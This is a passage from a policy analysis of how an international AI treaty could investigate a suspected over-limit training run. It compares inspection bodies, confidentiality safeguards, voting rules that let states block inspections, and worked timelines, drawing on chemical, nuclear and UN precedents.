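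UNSCOM had already left Iraq by the time of the revelations, withdrawing in December 1998, hours before American and British air strikes. The revelations badly damaged its claim to be neutral and helped make its return impossible. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. Iraq did not admit them until November 2002, nearly four years after UNSCOM left.

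Coe and Vaynman argue that the 2003 Iraq war would have been avoided if inspections had not threatened the regime's security. That is doubtful, because the new inspectors visited presidential sites and found no stockpiles, yet the United States still invaded within four months of their return. Coe and Vaynman are more convincing when they argue, more narrowly, that a neutral inspectorate solves the problem only if each side trusts it to report violations and to keep the other side's spies out.

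An AI agency would be at least as attractive to intelligence services as UNSCOM was. It should employ its own inspectors, own its equipment and let the host examine every device. It would still need tips from governments, but in return it should give them only the findings it gives everyone else.

### Devices that answer only yes or no

Inspectors can't leak confidential information if they never see it. During negotiations on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States devised a way to monitor a Soviet factory with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. From the late 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA specialists applied the same idea to plutonium from weapons, using equipment designed to show only a green or red light, though no treaty has used this equipment.

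An AI version might work as follows:

1. Both sides agree on one question, such as whether any run at the site in March exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and on the program that will answer it.
2. They install the program on an isolated computer inside the accused state, built from parts that both have examined.
3. The operator loads the logs, code and saved models.
4. The computer checks the records against each other and repeats randomly chosen pieces of the work.
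5. It displays "yes", "no" or "records incomplete", and the data stay in the building.

The third answer is needed because missing logs should not count as evidence of innocence. The computer's answer, like a cryptographic proof, covers only the data the operator loads, so inspectors would still need independent evidence of how much work the chips did.

The three technical layers that Baker and colleagues described in July 2025 could supply such evidence, but each has a drawback. Chip security features could show the most about how operators use the chips, but the supplier might have built in a flaw. The strongest devices for intercepting traffic would need redesigned hardware. Analysing power-sensor readings would probably need a separate computer cluster that both sides could guard.

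These methods were still immature in 2026. In August Daley cited recent work that measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks. He thought no one had yet shown that this could be done for a whole monitoring system against a hostile state. Cryptographers can already set limits on what a well-designed proof reveals, under stated assumptions, but those limits don't cover what a rival might learn from cameras, power lines or employees who talk.

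Yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if inspectors may repeat the question with different thresholds. Suppose inspectors know that a run used between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP and can ask whether it exceeded any figure they choose. Each answer can halve the range on a logarithmic scale, so ten answers would give the size of the run to within about 1%. The agreement should therefore fix the threshold and limit the number of questions.

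Short answers are also hard to defend. If the computer reported a violation, B would say it was faulty, and A would have no logs to show anyone. These devices would be more useful for clearing an innocent state than for proving a case against a guilty one. A reported violation should lead to managed access, in which a few inspectors could examine the relevant records at the site.

### Separating the answer from everything else

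Daley's main requirement is what he calls filterability, meaning that the answer about compliance should be separable from all other information, both technically and through institutional rules. The inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Daley does not consider a promise to ignore irrelevant secrets sufficient, because it would require the state to trust the inspector.

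To meet this requirement, the technical body would specify what each monitoring method could reveal to a capable adversary, then test how much leaked when someone repeated a query or combined the results with other data. It would also limit how long it kept information and give the inspected state records to audit. UNSCOM would have fallen far short of the requirement, because Iraq couldn't tell what the equipment in its buildings was recording or who received the results.

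According to Daley, improvements in analysis make leakage harder to limit. A series of reports that list only how much computing a laboratory used could reveal the timing of its experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements, publications and chip purchases, the reports might show when its next model was due. A state also has to consider what future AI systems could learn from data that a rival stores today.

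He thinks this could start a vicious circle. The inspected state releases less data because it fears what a rival could infer, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the inspected state more fearful. Better analysis would restore some of the lost ability to detect cheating, but it would also increase what each piece of data might reveal.

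The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong the effect would be. It also applies more to permanent monitoring than to a single investigation. In the test case, A would ask about one month at one site, so there would be no long series of reports to analyse. However, investigators would examine that month much more closely than routine monitors would.

Limits on keeping data also make it harder to re-examine a finding, which someone may challenge years later. The OPCW could re-examine the Kafr Zeita cylinder only because it had kept the cylinder since 2017. For AI, a reasonable solution would be to leave a copy of the evidence at the site, encrypted so that neither side could open it alone. B could still destroy the copy, but inspectors could report that B had done so.

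### The draft treaty's two rules on sharing

Two rules in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues seem to conflict. Inspectors on a challenge inspection may pass on only information relevant to the agreement, but the Coalition Technical Body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered.

The two rules are compatible if the inspectors leave irrelevant secrets out of their report and the technical body then passes on the whole report. This would work for a challenge inspection if the inspectors were disciplined and did not also report privately to their own governments.

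It would not protect information that reached the technical body in other ways. Inspectors can't remove data from a facility where they are approving a training run, but the technical body can ask for saved copies of the model, including the finished version. Read literally, the sharing rule would then let the US and Chinese governments obtain models from each other's companies. Most of these models would be below the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

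Informants could be in more danger. The draft forbids the technical body from revealing their identities unless strictly necessary. But the technical body would have to send their reports to the government they were informing on, and even an anonymous report might contain details that only three employees knew. Allies would have a similar worry. If Japan gave the technical body intelligence about a hidden Chinese data centre, China would be entitled to see it.

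To limit how much information is handed over, negotiators could give each power the right to repeat any check at the site, on computers both trust, instead of the right to its own copy of the data. Both powers could still reach their own conclusions. The sharing rule should also explicitly exclude saved models, informants' reports and intelligence from third countries.

### Who sees the data and who can punish a leak

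The table describes the four options as their precedents worked, without yes-or-no devices.

| Option | Who sees the raw data | Who sees the conclusion | Who can punish a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty agency, under OPCW rules | Inspectors who are not nationals of the accuser or the accused, and the agency's staff if they need to | All member states | The Director-General, and national courts if he waives immunity |
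| UN mechanism | Experts from the roster and laboratories in several countries | All UN members | Employers and home governments, and courts if the UN waives immunity |
| Ad hoc panel | Panel members and the institutes they hire | Whoever the mandate names, such as the Security Council | Whoever the mandate names; after the panel dissolves, mainly home governments |
| Reciprocal inspection | The rival's officials | The two governments, unless they agree to publish | The inspecting government; the host can only expel inspectors or refuse them |

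A treaty agency offers the best protection in principle, because it can keep the accuser's nationals away from the raw data and has continuing control over its staff. UNSCOM's experience shows that this protection depends on who employs the inspectors. The sharing rule in the draft AI treaty would remove much of the agency's advantage.

The UN mechanism would have more trouble protecting confidential information, because its AI specialists might return to jobs with the accused company's competitors. The organisers of an ad hoc panel can screen members for such ties. They can also write penalties for leaks into each member's contract, along with a ban on working for a competitor for a year or two after the investigation.

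Reciprocal inspection keeps the findings within the smallest group, which helps if the parties mainly fear publicity. With AI, they usually fear disclosure to their rival more, and under this arrangement the rival's own officials would read the logs. If an engineer from country A brought home country B's training methods, A's government would have little reason to punish her.

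## Who can block an investigation: decision rules compared

A government can try to block an investigation at three points: when somebody decides whether to start it, when the investigators arrive at the site, and when they report. A government that fails at one point may still succeed at the next.

The decision rules for AI agreements come from published proposals, mainly one draft treaty, and the others come from arms control treaties, the UN Charter and UN guidelines. No state has used the inspection procedures of the chemical weapons or test-ban treaties in a real dispute, so governments may not vote in practice as the rules would allow.

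### How many states it takes to stop the start

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 Executive Council members, or 31 states, vote to stop it. The accusing and accused states can't take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to vote against the inspection, so it would go ahead if nine of them abstained or stayed away.

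The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) has the opposite default, under which an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 Council members vote for it within 96 hours of the request. If neither the accuser nor the accused is a member, 22 members can stop the inspection by withholding their votes. If both are members, neither can vote, and 20 of the other 49 can stop it.

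| Procedure | Decision rule | Smallest group that can stop the start |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection, Chemical Weapons Convention | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 members object | 31 states |
| On-site inspection, test-ban treaty | Needs 30 of 51 votes | 20 to 22 states |
| Security Council panel | Needs nine of 15 votes and no veto | One permanent member, or any seven members |
| Secretary-General's Mechanism | No vote | The Secretary-General, by declining |
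| Short-notice inspection, INF Treaty | No vote, within the quota and the list of sites | None |
| Challenge inspection, draft AI treaty | Consensus of the United States and China | Either of them |

Whether an inspection needs votes to approve it or votes to block it matters mainly because many governments prefer not to take sides. When the UN General Assembly created its evidence mechanism for Syria in 2016, 105 states voted in favour, 15 voted against, and the other 73 abstained or didn't vote. If the test-ban treaty's 51-member Council split in the same proportions, about four members would vote against an inspection and about 28 would vote for it, two short of the 30 needed to approve it. On the chemical weapons treaty's Council, the same split would produce about three votes against, far short of the 31 needed to block an inspection, so it would go ahead.

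An investigation into a dispute between the United States and China would be hard to block even under the test-ban rule. The treaty divides the Council's seats among six regions, and the largest groups have ten, ten and nine seats. With the two disputants excluded, any two regional groups would have at most 19 members, one short of the 20 needed to block an investigation. China would therefore need supporters in at least three regions, though they would only have to abstain.

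Rules on evidence can also block an investigation. An inspection request under the test-ban treaty must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, on technical information from a state's own satellites and sensors, or on both, so an informant's testimony would not be enough by itself. If an AI agreement copied this rule, a state could not request an inspection of a secret research programme that it knew about only from a former employee.

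The Secretary-General's Mechanism looks the hardest to block, since no government votes on whether to investigate. Under UN guidelines, the Secretary-General should refuse an on-site investigation only in "extraordinary circumstances" if the accuser's information warrants one. But he decides whether it does, and he has reason to avoid offending the permanent members of the Security Council, any of which can veto his reappointment, as the United States did to Boutros Boutros-Ghali in 1996. No one has shown that this has kept a Secretary-General from investigating, but it would be a natural worry in a dispute between the United States and China.

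States can also stop or limit an investigation by vote after it begins. The test-ban inspection team must send a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval, and 26 Council members can then end the inspection. The team also needs 26 votes in favour to drill for evidence or to stay longer than 60 days. If an AI agreement required a similar vote before inspectors could open training logs, the accused party would have another chance to find allies to block the inspection just before it became useful.

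### How the draft AI treaty reverses the chemical rule

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead unless the Convention's Executive Council votes to stop them. Under their draft, an inspection instead needs the agreement of every member of its own Executive Council. The first members would be the United States and China, so if B in the test case were either of them, it could veto the inspection of its own data centre.

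If B were a third country, it would have no vote, but a single ally on the Council could block the investigation. Enlarging the Council would make this worse, because each new member would also get a veto and could use it to protect an ally.

The draft's Council is meant to resemble the IAEA's board of governors, where no member has a veto. In April 1993 that board voted 28 to two, with China voting against, to declare North Korea in breach of its obligations. Under the draft's consensus rule, China alone could have blocked the declaration.

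The accused would also have other vetoes. It must approve the inspectors and, if it sits on the Council, any ruling that it broke the agreement. But a state can take Protective Actions such as military strikes without a vote, though it should normally try sanctions and similar measures first. The Council reviews the action afterwards, presumably by consensus, so a Council member could veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

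In a dispute between the two powers, A would therefore need B's agreement to inspect the data centre but not to bomb it. This is the most serious flaw in the draft's decision rules, because Scher and colleagues want their dispute procedure to reduce the need for Protective Actions.

### Would the great powers join without a veto?

The best defence of the consensus rule is that neither the United States nor China would sign a treaty without it. An agreement that leaves out either country would do little to control frontier AI, so a weak right to inspect may be better than a strong one that binds only smaller countries. Scher and colleagues are surely right that powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests.

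There is limited historical support for this defence. The United States and China both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which neither can veto an inspection of its own territory. During the 1996 test-ban negotiations, China pressed for a high approval threshold but settled for much less than a veto, in a compromise with the United States that raised the threshold from a simple majority to 30 votes.

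Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States gave up the power to stop an inspection from starting. But the law Congress passed in 1998 to implement the convention allowed the President to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Great powers probably care most about this power to keep inspectors out.

Both countries might insist on more protection for AI than the United States did for chemical weapons. AI is much more important to their armed forces and economies, and by the 1990s the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so it had fairly little to hide. But a veto over starting an investigation would give them little extra protection, because they could still refuse entry. It would mainly spare them the embarrassment of breaking a promise.

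Supporters of the draft could also point out that much of its monitoring needs no vote, including the on-site approval of medium-sized training runs and the register of large chip clusters that each state would update at least every 90 days. This is a good answer for declared data centres, but it doesn't help with undeclared ones, where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden run.

### What a refusal proves

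The other defence of the consensus rule is that the accuser would learn something from a veto, because if B had nothing to hide, it could clear its name by letting inspectors in.

How much A could learn from a refusal depends on how often innocent states refuse. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B carried out the forbidden run, and that a guilty B would refuse an inspection 90% of the time. If an innocent B would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal should raise A's estimate to 90%. If an innocent B would refuse 60% of the time, to protect its companies or its military secrets, the estimate should rise only to 60%.

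States have blocked inspections both to hide violations and for other reasons. North Korea had undeclared plutonium to hide in 1993, but Iraq obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s after suspending its weapons programmes, and Russia's refusal of New START inspections in 2022 had much to do with the war in Ukraine. These cases are too few to show how often a refusal conceals a violation, but they show that secrecy and politics can lead a state to refuse even when it isn't hiding one.

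A veto by B in the Council would be weaker evidence of a violation than a refusal to admit inspectors. Under the draft treaty, B must give access only after the Council has called for an inspection. B could vote against one without breaking a promise, and it could say that A's evidence was too weak. An innocent state could do this fairly easily. Turning away a team that the treaty obliges it to admit would do B more harm, so an innocent B would probably do it less often and A could learn more from a refusal.

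Better protection for confidential information would also make refusals more informative. If inspectors could check the disputed run without seeing B's models or its customers' data, B would have fewer innocent reasons to keep them out.

Even a very suspicious refusal would leave most of the factual questions open, including whether the run used 10^25 FLOP or only slightly more than the limit, when it took place, and whether the government knew about it. A refusal could reasonably justify closer monitoring or a pause in chip sales to B, but it would be a poor basis for a military strike. An AI agreement should state that a refusal alone is not credible evidence to justify a strike.

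### Why the host can still keep inspectors out

In practice, the host state can block an inspection approved under any decision rule, even one ordered by the Security Council, unless other states are prepared to use force. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test-ban treaty both oblige members to permit approved inspections, but neither treaty's organisation has troops or police to enforce this, and the host controls visas, airspace and access to the site.

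A host can also find lawful reasons for delay. Under the test-ban treaty, it must give access, but taking into account any constitutional rules it has on property, searches and seizures. A company that owned a suspected data centre could ask a court to decide whether inspectors needed a warrant. An AI agreement should require governments to pass laws on this before the agreement takes effect, because logs could disappear during a court case.

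Another test-ban rule, that no state has to accept two inspections at once, would be especially awkward for AI. The rule makes sense for a nuclear explosion, which happens in one place. But one inspection can last up to 130 days if the Council extends it, so if a company spread a training run over several data centres, B could admit inspectors to one and lawfully keep the others closed for months.

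Treaties differ in what follows a refusal:

- Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the team must report how much access it had. The Council can then recommend measures to the conference of all members.
- Under the test-ban treaty, members can suspend some of the state's rights if it doesn't correct the problem by a deadline. They can also recommend collective measures or take the matter to the UN, but they can't expel the state.
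- Under the Secretary-General's Mechanism, a refusal breaks no binding obligation. The Secretary-General should tell all UN members why he couldn't send a team.
- Under the draft AI treaty, the Council could demand that the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. If the state sat on the Council, it could veto both.

Most of these consequences need another vote, so a state with enough allies can refuse entry and then block the response. In practice, reluctant governments have let inspectors in when refusing would have brought them immediate harm. Syria had delayed the UN team for months in 2013 but admitted it to Ghouta within days under the threat of American air strikes, and China allows export-control checks so that its companies can keep their access to American goods.

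An AI agreement could apply the second kind of pressure automatically, without a vote. For example, a state that had not admitted an approved team within five days might lose its right to inspect others and to import AI chips. The import ban would hurt the United States, which designs most of the leading chips, much less than a country that depends on foreign ones. Negotiators would need a comparable penalty for the United States, and finding one could be among the hardest parts of the bargain.

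If the host still refuses, investigators can work from outside. Under a little-known procedure in the Convention, the Council may ask the Director-General to set up a group of experts to examine all the available information and write a factual report. This would help trace chips and payments in the test case, although the most important logs would still be in B.

### Who can suppress or reject the findings

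The main question after an investigation is whether governments must approve the report before it is circulated. The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties both require the Director-General to send the final report to all members. The accused state can comment but has no veto. Under the test-ban treaty, it has 48 hours to respond to the draft, and the Director-General should accept its proposed changes "wherever possible" and attach its comments. Dissenting inspectors may also have their observations attached.

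Requiring governments to agree on a conclusion gives an accused state much more power, because it has little reason to agree that it is guilty. Neither of the two formal meetings under the Biological Weapons Convention produced an agreed finding, and Russia and China could keep passages out of the UN reports on North Korea. Such reports can still be influential when governments do agree.

The draft AI treaty falls in between. The technical body must share everything with the United States and China, so neither could hide the findings from the other. But Article X gives other members no right to the report. If the two countries settled a dispute privately, dozens of others that had accepted the same limits might never learn what the inspectors had found.

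Publishing the facts is also much easier than agreeing on what to do about them. Under the general rule in OPCW's *Executive Council*, decisions on matters of substance need a two-thirds majority, or 28 of 41 votes, so 14 members can block a ruling by opposing it or abstaining. The accused state cannot vote on stopping an inspection, but the Convention doesn't exclude it from the vote on whether it broke the treaty. The test-ban treaty does exclude the accused state from that vote, although its Council needs 34 of 51 votes for such a ruling.

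These votes can be close. In July 2020, three months after investigators blamed Syria's air force for the attacks on Ltamenah, the OPCW's Council gave the Syrian government 90 days to correct its declaration and take other steps. As HSToday reported, the Council also ordered inspections twice a year at two sites linked to the attacks, and agreed to recommend action by all OPCW members if Syria failed to comply. The vote was 29 to three, with nine abstentions. If two of the governments in favor had abstained instead, the decision would have failed with only three votes against it.

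Syria missed the deadline, and the following April the conference of all members suspended some of its rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference needs two-thirds of those "present and voting", so the abstentions did not count. If it had needed two-thirds of all 193 members, the decision would have fallen 42 votes short. An AI agreement should use the conference's rule for both bodies, so that governments can abstain without protecting the accused.

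### Rules that would make blocking harder

The effect of excluding the accuser and the accused from the vote depends on whether an inspection goes ahead by default. Under the chemical rule, exclusion makes blocking harder, because the accused can no longer supply one of the 31 votes needed against the inspection. Under the test-ban rule, it makes blocking slightly easier. The accuser can no longer vote in favour, but the inspection still needs 30 votes, so 20 other states can stop it instead of 21.

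Excluding the parties to a dispute from the vote would have a much larger effect on bodies with vetoes. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must already abstain when the Security Council votes on measures for peaceful settlement, which include investigations. Council members have mostly ignored this rule for decades, so copying it into an AI treaty would not be enough. The draft treaty's Council has only two members, so excluding both parties to a dispute between the United States and China would leave nobody to vote.

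A better rule for that Council would require consensus to block an inspection, so that it would go ahead unless both powers agreed to stop it. The accuser would be unlikely to agree, so in practice either power could start an inspection of the other. The draft's limit of 20 inspections a year in any one country would restrain abuse, and the Council could reserve some of those for requests from other members.

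The draft already lets the technical body's Director-General act before the Council votes. In an emergency, the Director-General can change the limits on training runs immediately, and the change lasts 30 days unless the Council extends it. Negotiators could give the Director-General the same power over inspections, but they would have to exempt inspections from the draft's general veto over the technical body's decisions. Thirty days would be long enough for inspectors to count the chips and copy the logs before politicians could interfere.

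Governments will worry that a rival might use such a rule to harass them. Under the test-ban treaty, the Council can penalize frivolous or abusive requests by making the accuser pay for the preparations and suspending its right to request inspections or to sit on the Council. Punishing abuse afterwards is better than requiring approval beforehand, because investigators could lose evidence during a delay of a few days. The penalties should not apply to an accuser who was honestly mistaken, or states would become even more reluctant to request inspections.

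The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would start an investigation without an accusation or a vote. They would work only if no council had to confirm the alarm. Under the test-ban treaty, 20 states could still stop an inspection after the monitoring network had detected an explosion. States that wanted to block an automatic investigation would probably try to influence whoever could change the trigger's threshold, so any change should take effect only after a delay and never apply to an alarm that had already gone off.

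A state could still keep inspectors out under any of these rules, but it would have to do so openly, in breach of a specific promise, instead of relying on a vote or on other governments' silence. The agreement should treat the refusal as a violation in its own right, with a fixed penalty. Whether the forbidden training run took place should still be decided on the evidence.

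## One disputed training run taken through each option

In the original test case, the run had finished before A complained. Suppose instead that an informant warns A early, and A makes its formal accusation two days after the run begins. Nobody has inspected a data centre under an AI agreement, so the day numbers below are calculations that combine timetables from arms control treaties, UN guidelines and the draft AI treaty with the delays inspectors met in chemical and nuclear cases.

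Days are counted from the start of the run. At 40% utilisation, the run passes the limit on day 2.9 and finishes on day 28.9. When A complains on day 2, the run has used about 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so B has not yet exceeded the limit. The calculations assume that B takes all the time the rules allow, that agency, UN and panel teams need one day to travel, and that B's company keeps training throughout.

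### An accused state that cooperates

A cooperative B meets every deadline and admits the team. The last column shows how long the nearest precedent would have taken.

| Option and source of its rules | Entry under the rules | Size of the run by then | Entry at the pace of the precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty agency, Chemical Weapons Convention | Day 8 | 2.8 times the limit | Day 9 to 16 |
| Treaty agency, draft AI treaty | Day 8, if the Council decides at once | 2.8 times the limit | No precedent |
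| UN mechanism, 1989 guidelines | Day 6 | 2.1 times the limit | Day 21 |
| Ad hoc panel, terms agreed in advance | Day 10 | 3.5 times the limit | Day 128, without advance terms |
| Reciprocal inspection, INF Treaty | Day 3.25 | 1.1 times the limit | Day 3.25, at listed sites only |

Under the written rules, every team would arrive too late to prevent the breach but while the run was still under way. The reciprocal team would arrive about nine hours after the run passed the limit. If the chips ran at 30% utilisation, the run would pass the limit on day 3.9, and that team would already be inside.

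Earlier entry can produce a weaker finding. On day 3.25 the run would be only 12% over the limit, and B could dispute such a small excess by arguing about how to count operations, an argument that would be hopeless by day 8. INF inspectors also had only 24 hours at a site, or 32 with the host's agreement, while a challenge inspection can last 84.

Scher and colleagues appear to allow a faster route than the one in the table, because their text lets a party request a challenge inspection without first seeking clarification. If the Council agreed immediately, inspectors could enter on day 3, just as the run passed the limit.

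The chemical timetable depends heavily on whether B has declared the site. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a guide for American companies, puts the longest wait after landing at 27 hours for a declared site, if the state accepts the requested perimeter, and 108 hours for an undeclared one. If B had declared the site, inspectors would therefore enter on about day 4.6 instead of day 8.

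A government's cooperation does not guarantee the company's. Under the American rules, officials ask the owner of the site for consent and seek a criminal warrant if the owner refuses. They also review and classify records before inspectors see them. For a data centre with weeks of logs, that review could take much of the 84 hours.

Past inspections took longer than the rules set out, for different reasons. According to OPCW (2018), chemical weapons inspectors took two weeks to reach the site at Douma, and security problems accounted for the second week. Reaching a data centre in a peaceful country should take closer to one week.

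The 2013 UN team lost time before Syria's bargaining became the main obstacle. The chronology in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013) shows that the team assembled 13 days after Syria's request and sent an advance party to Cyprus after 18 days. The guidelines recommend three days. The UN might have moved faster if Syria had already given permission, but it was relying on experts who had other jobs.

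The panel's figure comes from the Joint Investigative Mechanism on Syria, which took 126 days to reach a working agreement with its host. The UN Security Council had intended to respond to the mechanism's proposed terms of reference within five days of receiving them.

Inspectors would take longer to produce written findings than to gain entry, except under the INF rules, where a joint report would be ready by about day 4.4. Under the chemical rules, a preliminary report would be ready on about day 16 and a final one on about day 42. If the investigation moved at the pace of the one in Douma, the final report would arrive on day 330. OPCW (2018) estimated that laboratory analysis of the Douma samples might take at least three to four weeks. Digital evidence would avoid most of the shipping, but specialists would still have to read the logs and repeat parts of the computation.

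A cooperative government could act much faster than this by ordering the company to pause the run. If it did so within about 21 hours of the complaint, the run would stop below the limit. A would then want inspectors mainly to confirm the pause and make sure nobody resumed the run elsewhere from a saved copy.

### A great power that refuses

Now suppose B is the United States or China and will not admit anyone. No option gets a team into the data centre, and the run finishes on day 28.9. The options still differ in how soon A can show that B has broken a promise and in who else would believe it.

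Reciprocal inspection gives the quickest answer. Under the INF timetable, B would have to deliver the inspectors to the site by day 3.2, so A would know of a refusal within about 30 hours of its complaint. A could close its own sites in response. Other governments would have only the two rivals' accounts of what happened.

A treaty agency with the chemical weapons rules would take until day 8, because B could spend the whole 108 hours negotiating without breaking the treaty. After that, a neutral official could report that B had failed to give access as promised. Under the draft AI treaty, B could veto the inspection in the Council and so never have to admit inspectors.

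The UN mechanism sets no deadline for a host to answer. The 2013 team arrived in Syria 151 days after Syria's own request. At that pace, inspectors would reach B on day 153, about four months after the run ended. The United Nations concluded that soil and similar samples from Khan al-Assal would have had negligible value after six months. The Syrian government, although it had asked for the investigation, also could not recover the blood and other samples it had itself collected from the victims.

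If A needed the Security Council to create an ad hoc panel, B would veto it. A panel whose terms the parties had agreed in advance could exist by day 9 and start work outside the country. Baker and colleagues list infrared satellite images, data-centre suppliers' documents and open-source reports among the ways to find hidden clusters. These sources could help the panel establish that the site was large, equipped with the right hardware and hot all month. They would not show whether the chips were training a model or running one for customers.

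A might try to fill that gap with a training log that its intelligence service had obtained. The panel would have to decide whether the log was genuine. In 2013 Russia and France each gave the UN team results from samples that they said contained sarin, and the team could not verify the chain of custody for either set. It treated both governments the same way, which was fair, but a panel that handled A's log as the team handled those results might have to set aside the best evidence in the case.

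For a dispute of this kind, the agency with chemical rules ranks first. It would take about five days longer than reciprocal inspection to expose a refusal, but it would give third countries a neutral record of it. Reciprocal inspection ranks second and a panel agreed in advance third. The UN mechanism ranks last because B could delay it without ever refusing.

### A smaller state without a veto

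If B were a smaller country with no seat on any council, the ranking would change. The agency would clearly rank first, because B could no longer veto an inspection under the draft AI treaty, and a Security Council panel would become possible. Both depend on B having no protector with a veto, which is a big assumption. Syria was also a smaller state, but Russia ended the panel that had blamed it.

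Reciprocal inspection loses most of its appeal because a small country may have little use for the right to inspect A's data centres. A would have to offer something else, as the United States did with North Korea when it suspected that an underground site at Kumchang-ri was a secret nuclear weapons plant. The two countries agreed on access after a seven-month stalemate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea to Open Suspected Arms Site to the U.S* (1999).

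North Korea first wanted a $300 million fee. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that the country accepted food aid instead and received 600,000 tons, worth about the same amount. In the agreement, which Acronym Institute (1999) reproduces, Washington also promised a step to improve political and economic relations. The *U.S.-DPRK Joint Press Statement* (1999) is dated 16 March. Acronym Institute records that the 14-member American team was at the site from 20 to 22 May, starting 65 days after the statement, and could do everything the two sides had agreed on.

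The inspectors found a vast set of tunnels and concluded that it was not a nuclear site. But American intelligence had seen trucks going in and out during the negotiations, according to South Korean sources quoted in The Irish Times' *US to inspect suspect North Korea nuclear sites*. The trucks may have carried nothing important, but because there were no inspectors at the exits, the visit could establish only what was there in May.

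At that pace, A's engineers would enter B's data centre after about nine months, when the logs could be gone. A could perhaps negotiate quicker access if B depended on imported chips. Either way, access would come from a one-off bargain rather than reciprocal inspection, and the next country under suspicion would know what A had given in exchange.

The UN mechanism gains less than the agency does, because a smaller B might find it harder to ignore the Secretary-General but would still have no duty to admit his team. For such a state, the likely ranking is therefore agency, Security Council panel, UN mechanism and reciprocal inspection. If B had a great-power protector on the Council, the panel would drop below the UN mechanism.

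### The options against the four criteria

In the table, "record" marks judgements based on what investigators or governments have done, and "untested" marks judgements based on an AI proposal, an unused treaty rule or an inference from either.

| Option | Speed | Expertise | Confidentiality | Blocking power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty agency | **Untested:** fairly fast, because staff and deadlines exist beforehand, but no state has requested a challenge inspection | **Untested:** good for counting chips, weaker on frontier training, because industry pays far more | **Untested:** strongest, because the rules exclude nationals of both sides from the team | **Record:** the host can still refuse, as North Korea did in 1993 |
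| UN mechanism | **Record:** slow without consent, because terms of access took five months in Syria | **Untested:** uneven, because an AI roster would rely on people with other employers | **Untested:** weak, because experts could return to competitors and all members receive the findings | **Record:** no vote can stop the start, but Iraq and Turkey refused entry in 1988 |
| Ad hoc panel | **Record:** slow when created during a dispute, because the Syria panel took 98 days to become fully operational | **Untested:** the best match, because the organisers can choose specialists for the case | **Untested:** moderate, because they can exclude competitors' staff but the panel later dissolves | **Record:** a veto can end a Council panel, as Russia showed in 2017 and 2024 |
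| Reciprocal inspection | **Record:** fastest, because INF inspectors entered listed sites within ten hours of naming them | **Untested:** strong between the two leading powers, if they can find engineers without company ties | **Record:** weakest, because the rival's own officials see the site, which made American drug companies wary in the 1990s | **Record:** either side can stop it, as Russia did in 2022 |

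Eight of the 16 cells in the table are based on the historical record. Seven of those concern speed or blocking power, where precedents involving missiles and poison gas apply fairly well to AI. The judgements about expertise are all untested, because none of these bodies has had to read a training log.

### Clarification, then inspection, then a report from outside

States can use several options in turn. The most natural sequence is to ask the accused state privately for an explanation, send agency inspectors if the answer is unsatisfactory, and turn to a panel or the UN if the accused state keeps the inspectors out. The dates below combine the draft treaty's five days for clarification with the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable for inspection.

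| Stage | Timing on paper | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Private clarification | Ends on day 7 | A written account from B that others can check |
| Agency inspection | Entry by day 13, final report by about day 47 | A count of the chips, interviews and whatever logs remain |
| Outside report after a refusal | Panel ready on day 20, report around day 175 | A neutral assessment that other governments can use |

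The last date is the least certain. It assumes that a panel takes a week to assemble and then works as fast as the UN commission that reported on the Khan Shaykhun attack about five months afterward, without entering Syria. That commission already existed, so a new panel might take longer.

Asking B for clarification is useful even if B lies, because B must commit to a specific story, such as that the chips were serving customers, before it knows what A can prove. If inspectors later find no customers, the false statement is also evidence. If B is honest, it might clear up the matter in a day. A private exchange also lets a government correct a company's violation without public embarrassment.

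The first stage delays entry by five days, from day 8 to day 13, during which the run grows from 2.8 to 4.5 times the limit. With the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days for clarification, entry would be delayed to day 18. The warning is a more serious problem than the delay, because B would learn of the accusation on day 2 and its company would have 11 days to delete logs before inspectors entered.

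Preparing for the inspection during clarification would recover most of the lost time. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets a state ask the Director-General, before submitting a request, whether the staff can act on it immediately. An AI agency could use the five days to choose a team and move it to a neighbouring country. If the Council's 12-hour window also ran during that period, and the host then had 24 hours instead of 108 to give access, inspectors would enter on day 8, no later than they would under the chemical rules without any clarification. B should also have to preserve its records from the moment clarification is requested.

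The agency could also borrow one element of reciprocal inspection. A's officials, whom B had approved long before, could arrive on day 3 to watch the exits, count chips and check that equipment stayed in place. Only the agency's neutral staff would later examine models and logs. The draft AI treaty lets officials from a member state watch a site until inspectors arrive. This arrangement would combine the fastest entry with the best protection of secrets, though nobody has tried it.

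The final stage should not wait for the UN to build an AI mechanism. A treaty could instruct the agency to appoint a panel automatically on the day B missed its deadline for access. The panel probably could not determine the run's size, but it could identify which parts of B's written account were false, which is a good reason to obtain that account first.

### Records that exist before anyone arrives

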